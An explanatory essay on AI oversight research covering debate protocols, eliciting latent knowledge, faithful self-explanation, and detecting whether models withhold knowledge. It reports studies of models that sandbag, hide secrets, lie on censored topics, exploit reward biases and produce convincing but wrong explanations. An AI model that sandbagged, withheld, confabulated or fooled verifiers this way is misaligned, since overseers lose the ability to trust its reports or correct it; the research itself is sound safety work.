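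Suppose the prover tries to obfuscate by offering 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 1% chance of being false. The prover will almost certainly pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point. If the prover repeats the trick, the error shrinks to 0.01%. The prover earns points in proportion to the error, so it gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

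The main theorem depends on how fragile the prover's argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of breaking down a claim ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the verdict on the main claim changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth. A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

For example, suppose the main claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. To overturn the majority, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong. If someone picked the 17 at random, each of the 66 would have about a 26% chance of being picked, so ρ is about 4. But a proof with 99 essential steps fails if a single step is wrong. If someone picked that step at random, each would have a 1 in 99 chance of being picked, so ρ is 99.

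For a debate with d levels of smaller claims, the theorem has two parts.

- **Completeness.** If an honest prover can answer every smaller claim and has a stable way of breaking down the question, it can nearly always secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For any prover, some estimator that uses only moderately more computation can hold the prover's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error, where p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly.

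A prover that wants the full payoff therefore has to answer almost every question correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability, because the estimator can defeat a fragile argument, whether true or false, by casting a little doubt on many claims. That is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the format needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the protocol "will simply return no answer" when stability fails, and that it isn't very useful if this happens often.

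The original theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrects. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the right answers in advance, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar one.

The theorem requires the prover to state the smaller claims and a person to be able to judge the last one, which a model can't do if it can't name the cues behind its intuition. Intuition might otherwise suit these rules, because a radiologist's first impression of a mammogram, for example, probably combines many small cues, more like a majority vote than a proof. Restating the impression in ten ways wouldn't help, because the resulting claims would all come from that one impression. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that people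 may become overconfident when an AI system gives them many pieces of evidence that look independent but share a source.

### Does this solve the problem?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the work for other researchers. In a reply underneath, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, thought most people who knew about the problem should see the work as a significant advance.

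They disagree partly about what the problem was. Barnes had always wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rejects honest arguments that look the same. Barnes noted that the new format excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Barnes seems correct about this. The theorem limits what a dishonest prover can gain, but it doesn't help an honest expert whose only argument is fragile.

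Barnes sees two ways debate could still work. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most questions or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The people in the 2020 debates might have done better by offering more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, researchers may find a format that shows whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. That would help with long proofs in subjects the debaters understand well. But Barnes points out that models might still have knowledge they can't support with an argument people can understand. A likely example is a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation.

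Pfau suggested an experiment that would test intuition more directly. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses some other theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the judge couldn't tell which proof is the textbook's by checking the logic. The honest debater would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

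A later theoretical paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes the limits more precise by simplifying the game. The critic either wins by showing that the defender's argument is too fragile, or picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the defender says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a random pick finds one at least a quarter of the time. If the defender says that only 50 support it, one bad paper could change the result, so the critic can immediately object that the argument is too fragile.

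With three levels and a ρ of 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time. The full argument could have almost a million claims at its lowest level. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which the earlier format did not guarantee.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can check such arguments with fundamentally fewer questions if people can only answer questions and nobody can see how they reach their judgments. This supports what Barnes and Christiano concluded from watching people argue. Better rules of debate won't be enough for an argument that is both long and fragile unless the rules use more than the judge's answers.

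### Trying it with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to hold prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. A stronger model replaced the human judge. The training had little effect. The 1B estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the smaller claims drifted from the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

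Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the theory. They think the failure reflects a mismatch between what the rules reward and what training can teach, not just scale. But they also list small model size among the likely causes, and they tried nothing larger than 8B parameters. They kept the debates shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test obfuscation. The study shows that a good strategy can exist without a model learning it, but not how prover-estimator debate would work with the best models of 2026.

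Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that weaker models judged stronger ones on code, logic and maths better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, as long as the judge was capable enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained on maths problems with another model as judge. When a single model was trained to score well with the judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate reduced this problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judges considered ten scientific and technological discoveries, and debate helped people more than models.

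Most of these tasks suit debate, because a good argument about code or maths can point to a specific line or step. Results on them are much weaker evidence about debate on questions where the better-informed side can offer only a trained intuition.

### Passing on what the data taught

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes suggests a different approach for knowledge that comes from patterns. A model would pass on what it had learned from the data instead of arguing about each answer, and people would use that knowledge to answer new questions themselves. This is a simplified version of an idea Christiano (2020) introduced in *Learning the prior*.

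Suppose some people who don't know dog breeds have to label photographs of dogs. They have one set that is already labelled and another that isn't. All the huskies in the labelled set are standing on snow, but some in the other set are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, since that rule works perfectly on the labelled set. A person would find it much more plausible that "husky" refers to the large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

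Imitative generalisation searches for the written instructions, z, with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is how likely they think label y is for photograph x if the instructions are right. The sum covers all the labelled photographs. Asking people about every possibility would take too long, so models learn to imitate their answers.

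Suppose people think the snow rule has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right and the wolf rule 1 in 100. Both fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the wolf rule wins. A surprising rule can still win if it fits the data much better than the obvious ones. People then use the winning rule to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns from those labels to label the rest.

Researchers did something similar by hand when they taught ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's, but the ophthalmologists seem to have learned only part of what the best networks can detect. Imitative generalisation would have to convey most of the rest to be a real alternative to trusting the network.

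Barnes considers this the biggest difficulty with written instructions, because words may not be able to convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. Instructions that contained everything a network has learned about images would be extremely long, and it's even less clear how to write instructions for predicting how a protein folds. Barnes hopes that debate could help people use a very long text, but then obfuscated arguments might become a problem again.

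The instructions could instead include a neural network with labels on its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People wouldn't need to know how the ear detector works. If they saw that a snow detector alone could trigger the answer "husky", they could reject the network as implausible. But they would have to check that the labels were true, since labeling the snow detector "husky" wouldn't make the network any less accurate on the original photographs.

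Barnes calls imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". In the discussion of the original idea, Christiano doubted it would be easier than the problem it was meant to solve. The instructions might have to look a lot like an ordinary network's weights to be as good as that network, and people would still have to understand them. The later *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan.

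### Should the judge believe a hunch?

Suppose a model thinks that a woman with a normal-looking mammogram needs another scan. Like a radiologist with a first impression, it has picked up something in the texture of the image. Its opponent correctly says that there is no lump, distortion or other visible sign of cancer. The model can't name anything for the judge to check. A judge who credits only arguments will send the woman home, even if the model's hunches are usually right.

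Returning no answer can also be unsafe. Someone still has to decide whether to call the woman back, and will now do so without drawing on the model's knowledge. Rejecting an unexplained plan is safer when people can carry on as before, for example when the plan is to change a program that already works.

A judge who accepts "I can't say why, but this looks wrong" cannot tell a real hunch from an invented one. Suppose that real hunches are right 80% of the time and that models invent the others to support wrong answers. Believing every hunch then beats tossing a coin only if more than 62.5% of them are real. That share may fall once the judge starts to believe hunches, because training then rewards models for claiming to have them. The opposing model can also claim a hunch, which leaves the judge with two conflicting claims and no stated reason for either.

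Even occasional mistakes by the judge could lead a model to make many more. Lechner and colleagues studied models that have to learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts. For some problems, if a model would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts raise that number to something proportional to d × k. When a model learns from ordinary labelled examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run.

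UK AISI suggests that researchers look for a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a debate could return a model's real best guess when no conclusive argument exists. This would suit intuitive knowledge much better than demanding a full argument. However, nobody could tell from the debate alone whether the guess was sincere, and a record of how often the model's earlier hunches had been right would have to come from outside the debate.

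## What does rewarding good explanations teach a model?

A developer could ask a model to explain its own answers and reward the good explanations, whereas debate rewards it for winning an argument. The experiments with Macbeth's condos showed that models can get better at describing themselves with training, so rewarding explanations might turn some tacit knowledge into words. But someone has to decide which explanations are good, and the model may just learn to give the ones that person likes.

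### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences. It considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake.

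The video would look fine, but the system could hardly have predicted it correctly without working out that a fake would be on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They imagine adding a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer, then hope that it also answers honestly in cases they can't follow.

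Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. When there is a fake on the pedestal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training data would even favour the human simulator, because it would copy them.

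Christiano and colleagues looked for a better training method by proposing one and then searching for a plausible case in which it would fail. In one proposal, one person tampers with the camera in a way that would fool a second person, then labels the video truthfully. A reporter that simulated the second person would get some answers wrong. But it could instead simulate a more thorough person who checks for every weakness a human might think of. It would then match the labels and still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody knows.

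AI assistants could teach people the physics, but this might take far more computing power than training the original system. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, as in imitative generalisation, but in the worst case no part of that model would correspond to anything people call a diamond.

These arguments show that things could go wrong, but not that they usually will. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the system already understands the situation, but they wanted a method that didn't depend on this.

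### When an honest answer earns nothing

Christiano and colleagues kept to questions that have clear answers in ordinary words. The system in the vault can answer honestly by saying "no". Tacit knowledge makes the problem worse because there may be no honest answer that the overseer can understand.

Suppose a model flags a mammogram because of the texture of the whole image, and a radiologist rewards the model for good explanations. The true explanation might be a weighted sum of a hundred measurements, such as skewness, that the radiologist can't check by looking. "Something about the texture" is honest but uninformative. "There is a slight distortion in the upper part of the breast" gets the highest reward because it sounds like what a colleague would say.

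In the diamond example, the honest reporter scores at least as well in training as the human simulator. Here the honest answer scores worse, so further training would make it rarer. The model could learn to confabulate without intending to deceive anyone, as the shoppers did when they praised the quality of identical stockings.

How often this happens depends on who gives the reward. A statistician with a computer could check the hundred measurements and reward the true explanation. The radiologist would also notice if the model described a large lump that wasn't there, so false reasons are least likely to be caught when they are hard to refute.

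### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Rewarding explanations would be less risky if people could tell when a fluent explanation supports a wrong answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested students on puzzles that involve finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle, then saw an AI model's answer, then saw an explanation of it in words or as a heat map. They could change their answer at each stage. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation barely changed their accuracy (48.8%) but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

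The second study gave separate groups of 20 students ten puzzles each. The AI had answered four of the ten incorrectly. Students who read an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers. Students who instead saw the probability the AI assigned to each option corrected 37.5%.

This evidence against explanations is weaker than it looks, because the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The comparison is also confounded, because the probabilities came from a different model, a network that specialises in these puzzles. When Cohen and colleagues ran a similar study with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the explanations did better.

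| What students saw with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles: accepted right answers | Visual puzzles: corrected wrong answers | Logic questions: accepted right answers | Logic questions: corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of every option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read the explanations got 72.5% of the logic questions right, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer. The students who read explanations were the only group to score higher than the AI, which got 60%, but they still missed more than half of its errors.

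Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can compare each step with the text of the question, whereas a description of a pattern of shapes is hard to write and hard to check. Their suggestion fits the worry about tacit knowledge well, but the evidence can't establish it. The two studies used different models, and in the logic study the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, which made the probabilities less useful.

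Other recent results are also mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations appeared to increase people's reliance on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no detectable effect of explanations on people's confidence or on how much they said they relied on the AI. So explanations don't always persuade people, and they sometimes inform them. But a developer who rewards explanations that people find convincing can't assume that those explanations will also help people spot errors.

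### Rewarding explanations that can be checked

One response is to reward an explanation only if it survives a serious attempt to deceive the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems.

The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

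The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
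3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the next round begins.

Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful solutions more accurate. The contractors also got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training had rewarded the prover for convincing another model, not them. The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The game worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover or had only a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

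The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for right answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. They tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check, while keeping the answer the same.

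In Kim and Lee's experiment with small, older models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A model trained with the ordinary game got 22.3%. They acknowledge that this model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They also did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

The translator may still write an argument that the solver never used. This is fine for a maths problem, and Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as letting a reader verify a solution while ignoring how the model found it. The method is less promising for reading mammograms. Later scans could show whether the model was right, but the translator would have to write an argument even though there may be no short one to write.

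### Rewarding explanations that match behaviour

An overseer who suspects a hidden purpose needs to know what caused an answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues described a way to reward models for mentioning the real causes of their answers.

Suppose a question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and asks why. The model answers "to be helpful". The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model changes its answer to "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the word "secretly". If the word had made no difference, the explanation should leave it out. The reward is therefore

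r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentions it. To evaluate a model, the researchers calculate the correlation between I and M over a whole set of questions, a measure called Phi-CCT. If half the insertions matter, and a model mentions 80% of those and 20% of the others, it scores 0.6. A model that always mentions the insertion scores 0, and so does one that never does.

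Two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Qwen, started with scores near zero. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.536 and Qwen scored 0.404. After training on hints such as a teacher's opinion, they scored 0.664 and 0.607, respectively. The best score on a new set of questions was 0.691.

The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models learned to detect the influence, but when asked for an explanation, they often still said something generic or said that the word had no effect. So a model can have information about its own decision and give it in reply to a direct question, yet leave it out when asked to explain. However, the paper gives the same three figures (0.664, 0.607 and 0.691) for the yes-or-no test as for the explanations, so one set may be a mistake.

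Another reason for caution is that the researchers used each model's behaviour before training to work out which insertions mattered, and never updated the list. A model could therefore improve its reward by describing how it used to behave. Guo and colleagues' penalty on changed behaviour might help, since even a version 200 times weaker than usual made explanations follow the model's current behaviour.

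In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model's chain of thought if it helps a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. In one example, someone has eaten the last doughnut, which their husband was saving, and the user suggests that this was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed and argued that it was a minor matter. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but its chain of thought argued that most people would disapprove and then said it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view.

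The training worked very well for planted hints. On one set of logic questions, the simulator went from catching 12% of influential hints to catching 87%, with false alarms below 3%. But when the researchers changed questions in more varied ways, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. The training also barely helped with hints that argued against an option. Rewarding or penalising what appears in a chain of thought can also make it less informative, as Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025).

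Planted hints are convenient because researchers know the cause in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for odd behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names caused most of these errors, because when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

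The researchers trained two Qwen models on thousands of such cases. Both got much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their behaviour, including in a new type of conversation. But when the models were trained to write full explanations, those explanations helped weak simulators predict the model's behaviour and misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The models had apparently learned more about how a thorough explanation looks than about how to give a correct one.

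The successful predictions may not have come from looking inward either. When the researchers trained a different model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, it predicted that behaviour equally well. This hardly matters to an overseer who only wants good predictions, but it does matter to anyone who hopes that such training gives a model access to its own tacit knowledge.

### What should the reward depend on?

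Rewarding explanations only for being convincing is the riskiest choice. Kirchner and colleagues used this reward to attack their verifiers. Against the smaller verifiers, a prover trained this way could learn to write convincing solutions, even though fewer than one in five were correct. Several rounds of training made the verifiers harder to exploit, but that training required knowing the right answers.

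In principle, a developer could reward an explanation for being grounded in the same causes as the decision. None of these projects did so, and Guo and colleagues checked for shared causes only after training. One option is to reward high attribution similarity, which Atkinson and colleagues used as a sign of grounding. But a model might learn to use the same parts for choosing and explaining while still describing its choice wrongly.

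Tools that describe a model's internal activity don't yet offer a good alternative. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of them to a capable model that had to predict the effects of edits, and none improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had made a difference. A reward based on such output would mostly encourage a model to mention the right topic.

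Rewarding explanations for predicting behaviour is the best of these options at present. It doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and it would expose the invented distortion in the mammogram, because removing that part of the image would not change the model's answer. But it covers only the changes somebody thinks to test, and the simulator has to be able to use the explanation. An explanation that relies on skewness will earn no credit if the simulator can't measure it.

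A model can also earn this reward by changing its decisions to suit its explanations. On two of the four datasets where Hase and Potts tested more varied questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more informative. The students who analysed their reasons for liking a jam similarly changed their judgments to suit those reasons. A model that flagged only mammograms with a distortion it could name would be easy to explain but would miss the cancers that show up only in the texture.

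## How can an overseer tell "can't say" from "won't say"?

A model that flags a mammogram and gives no useful reason may be unable to put its reason into words, or it may be withholding it. More training in writing explanations could help if the model is unable to explain, but might only make it more convincing if it is withholding the reason. Psychologists have a similar problem with suspects who claim to have forgotten a crime.

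### Suspects who say they can't remember

About 20% to 30% of people who commit violent crimes say they can't remember doing so, according to *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018). Some are telling the truth, since very heavy drinking or a head injury can stop the brain from storing memories. But others may fake memory loss to avoid giving the police details or to get a lighter sentence.

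Jelicic describes a man called Randy, who had stabbed his girlfriend and said he remembered nothing about it. Forensic scientists had worked out almost exactly what happened, but nobody had told Randy or his lawyer. Examiners used this information to write 25 two-answer questions. One asked whether the victim had one wound in the chest and two in the neck, or two in the chest and one in the neck. Ten forensic psychologists then picked the answers that seemed most plausible, to check that nobody could work out the correct ones by common sense. Five questions failed this check, and Randy got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong.

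Someone who knows nothing should get about half of such questions right, but someone who knows the answers and avoids them will do worse. With 100 questions, a guesser has about a 0.3% chance of getting 36 or fewer right, so a score of 36 strongly suggests that the person recognised the right answers.

Randy's result is weaker evidence, because a guesser gets at least 14 out of 20 wrong almost 6% of the time. The chance that his amnesia was genuine, given that score, also depends on how many suspects fake amnesia and how often fakers score this badly, so Jelicic is wrong to conclude that it was less than 6%. The court also knew that Randy had taken no drink or drugs and that he claimed to remember nothing at all, whereas people with real amnesia usually keep a few fragments.

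A careful faker can beat the test by aiming for a chance score. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) say in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion of fakers deliberately randomise their answers. They asked 73 people to fake red-green colour blindness and looked at whether the order of the answers could reveal who was randomising. So a score near 50% is expected from ignorance but doesn't prove it.

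An overseer could give a model the same kind of test by asking, for example, whether higher ceilings count for or against a condo. But a score below chance means less here. Atkinson and colleagues trained small Qwen models only to make choices, and some of them reported the opposite of what their choices showed, although they hadn't been trained to hide anything. Such a score suggests that information about the choices somehow reaches the report, but it doesn't show that the model is avoiding the truth.

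### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model rejects a supplier and gives no reason or a false one. There are four main explanations, and more than one may be true.

The model may have no access to the reason, because the information behind the decision never reaches the parts that write the report. If so, it should also fail to explain harmless decisions that it makes in the same way, no matter who asks.

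The model and the overseer may share no concepts. If so, the model should do better with a specialist, or when it can answer by sorting examples.

The model may only be imitating the explanations people give, because it was never trained to report its own reasons. If so, training it on some correct reports should help, even on subjects that the training didn't cover.

Finally, the model may be withholding the reason because of a goal or a trained habit. It should then explain itself least on topics where explaining could work against its goal, or where its training discouraged it from talking.

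| Test | No access | No shared concepts | No training in reporting | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask two-way questions | Near chance | Above chance if it can judge examples | Near chance, sometimes reversed | Below chance, or carefully near it |
| Change the stakes | No change | No change | No change | Report changes |
| Map the silences | Same type of computation, any topic | Wherever the listener lacks the words | Most reports about itself | Sensitive topics |
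| Train it to report, then use new items | Little improvement | Better with numbers or examples than with plain words | Large improvement | Improvement, perhaps not on sensitive topics |
| Compare it with another model | Other model does at least as well | Both fail | Other model is ahead until training | Other model is ahead on sensitive topics |
| Look inside | Information missing where reports form | Information present but hard to name | Information present but unused | Information present during the denial |

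### Changing what is at stake

The most direct test for withholding is to change what the model stands to lose and see whether its report changes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a set of transcripts in which models deny knowing the answer to a question after the user states a harmful intent. If a model answers the same question when the user states no such intent, it evidently knew the answer. This also shows that a developer may want a model to withhold an answer.

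*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a cleverer version of the test. Models tended to say that they behaved better than they did, and they denied nearly everything when asked about flattery and harmful behaviour. This could be withholding, so the researchers tried a list experiment, a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. People say only how many statements on a list are true, so nobody has to confess openly. Some people see a list that includes the embarrassing statement, and others see the same list without it. The difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share of people counted that statement as true.

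If the models had been avoiding open admissions, they should have admitted more through the counts. They didn't, even though the experiment was large enough to detect a difference. This is fairly good evidence that they didn't know how they behaved. But a habit of denial could affect the counts too, and a model may not realise that a count gives it cover.

When the researchers in the same study asked how AI assistants in general would behave, most of the understatement disappeared. This result is harder to interpret, because a model protecting its own reputation would answer this way, and so would a model that had read a lot about AI assistants but knew little about itself.

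A report can also change because the new question is worded differently. An overseer should therefore try several wordings and make the same changes to questions on harmless topics for comparison.

### Where the silences fall

Some Chinese models give false or evasive answers about politically sensitive subjects, although they answer other questions well. These models are a realistic example of withholding by trained habit because researchers didn't have to create the behaviour for an experiment.

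*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that in ordinary chats on such subjects, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned about 15% of the relevant facts, lied in about 38% of its responses and refused to answer in about 16%. When the researchers had it continue a text instead of replying as an assistant, it mentioned about 62% of the facts and lied in under 6% of responses. Its honesty score rose from 15 to 83, compared with 94 for GPT-4.1 Mini, an American model. A large Qwen3.5 model's score rose from 27 to 76 with the same method, but only to 51 when the researchers showed it sample answers first.

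So the models had the facts, and whether they stated them depended on the subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, said that it carried the 1 when it had added 36 and 59 by another method. Addition isn't a sensitive topic, and there is no obvious reason to hide how it was done, so lack of access or training is a much better explanation than concealment.

The pattern can mislead an overseer when the sensitive topics are also the ones the model finds difficult. For example, a model may say nothing about a weapon because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. A model that is deliberately hiding what it knows could also feign ignorance of a few harmless topics to make its silence look more natural. The evidence from the Chinese models is strong mainly because the researchers recovered the missing facts when they changed the method.

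### Getting a secret out

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it.

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word. The researchers call it Taboo, after the party game.
- Another follows an instruction written in a simple code, such as an order to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction says.
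- The third gives advice that suits a woman, or in another version a man, while saying that it doesn't know the user's gender.

A smaller model then tried to guess each secret with the help of different elicitation methods. The best methods used prefilling, which means writing the start of a passage for a model to continue. The researchers began the secret-keeping model's reply with words like "My secret is:", or had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. With this help, the smaller model guessed correctly more than 90% of the time for both the coded instruction and the user's gender.

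Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. A model that refuses to answer may not need to call up its secret, so there is often nothing to find. An early draft of the study reported much better results for these methods on Taboo. The researchers later realised that their training data was too narrow and had left unusually obvious traces, so they retrained the models with unrelated conversations mixed in. Adding random noise to the models' activity did little for any of them, and neither did showing them many examples of assistants giving secrets away.

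Almost no method worked on Taboo, even though its hints prove that it knows the word. An overseer who tried every method without success might decide that the model couldn't say the word, when its training had strongly suppressed that one English word. The success rate improved when the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language. So a model stating something it had denied knowing is good evidence of withholding, but failing to elicit anything is only weak evidence of inability.

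An overseer should test the answer a prefill produces against what the model does, because a model with no secret will still write something after "My secret is:". Newer models may also notice the prefill. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 spotted between 9% and 35% of prefills that went against its preferences. Models also often went back to their usual answer without mentioning that someone else had written the beginning.

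### Training a model to report

If a model can report its reasons after a little training, it probably already had most of what it needed to do so. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool on this idea in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of copies of a language model, each to have a known habit, such as playing down the risk of fire. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make every copy describe its own habit when asked. An overseer can then add the same adapter to a new model whose habits nobody knows.

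The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden habits, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. The makers had also trained the models not to confess. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool and 44% using the best tool that reads internal activity. The adapter got a correct description at least once from 50 of the 56.

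The adapter was less effective at revealing the reason behind a group of habits. One model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model reported exploiting 16 of 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores.

The adapter also often makes a model report a habit from the adapter's training when the model has no such habits. Improvement on familiar items is therefore almost no evidence, so the test needs new items and some models with no such habits.

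Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. In one experiment, they added a single fixed list of numbers to the model's activity at one layer, and the model described its habits correctly more than twice as often. Such a small change couldn't contain descriptions of all those habits, so the information must already have been in the model. But this doesn't show that the model could have reported it before and was holding back. The addition might overcome a habit of secrecy, or it might supply a connection the model lacked between the information and its reports. More extensive training is even more likely to create an ability instead of revealing one.

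Training may also teach a model facts about itself that it can then recite. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this doubt about the models that learned to choose like Macbeth.

A failure to report may also be temporary. Atkinson and colleagues' largest Qwen model learned to choose well long before it could describe the basis for its choices. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a model learned to switch to French in response to a trigger. It hardly ever reported this until it had learned the behaviour properly, and then reported it more than half the time. The delay differed between the two results, but in both cases an early test would have been misleading about what the model could later report.

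### When a model pretends to be less able

The same problem comes up when a model does badly on an ability test, because it may be unable to do the task or may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest in which one team trained five models and another team had to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two of the five did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password.

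The investigators judged only one of the five models correctly at first, and only two after they were allowed to train the models. Sandbaggers that had learned to imitate a real, weaker model were especially hard to catch, much like a suspect who aims for a score of 50%.

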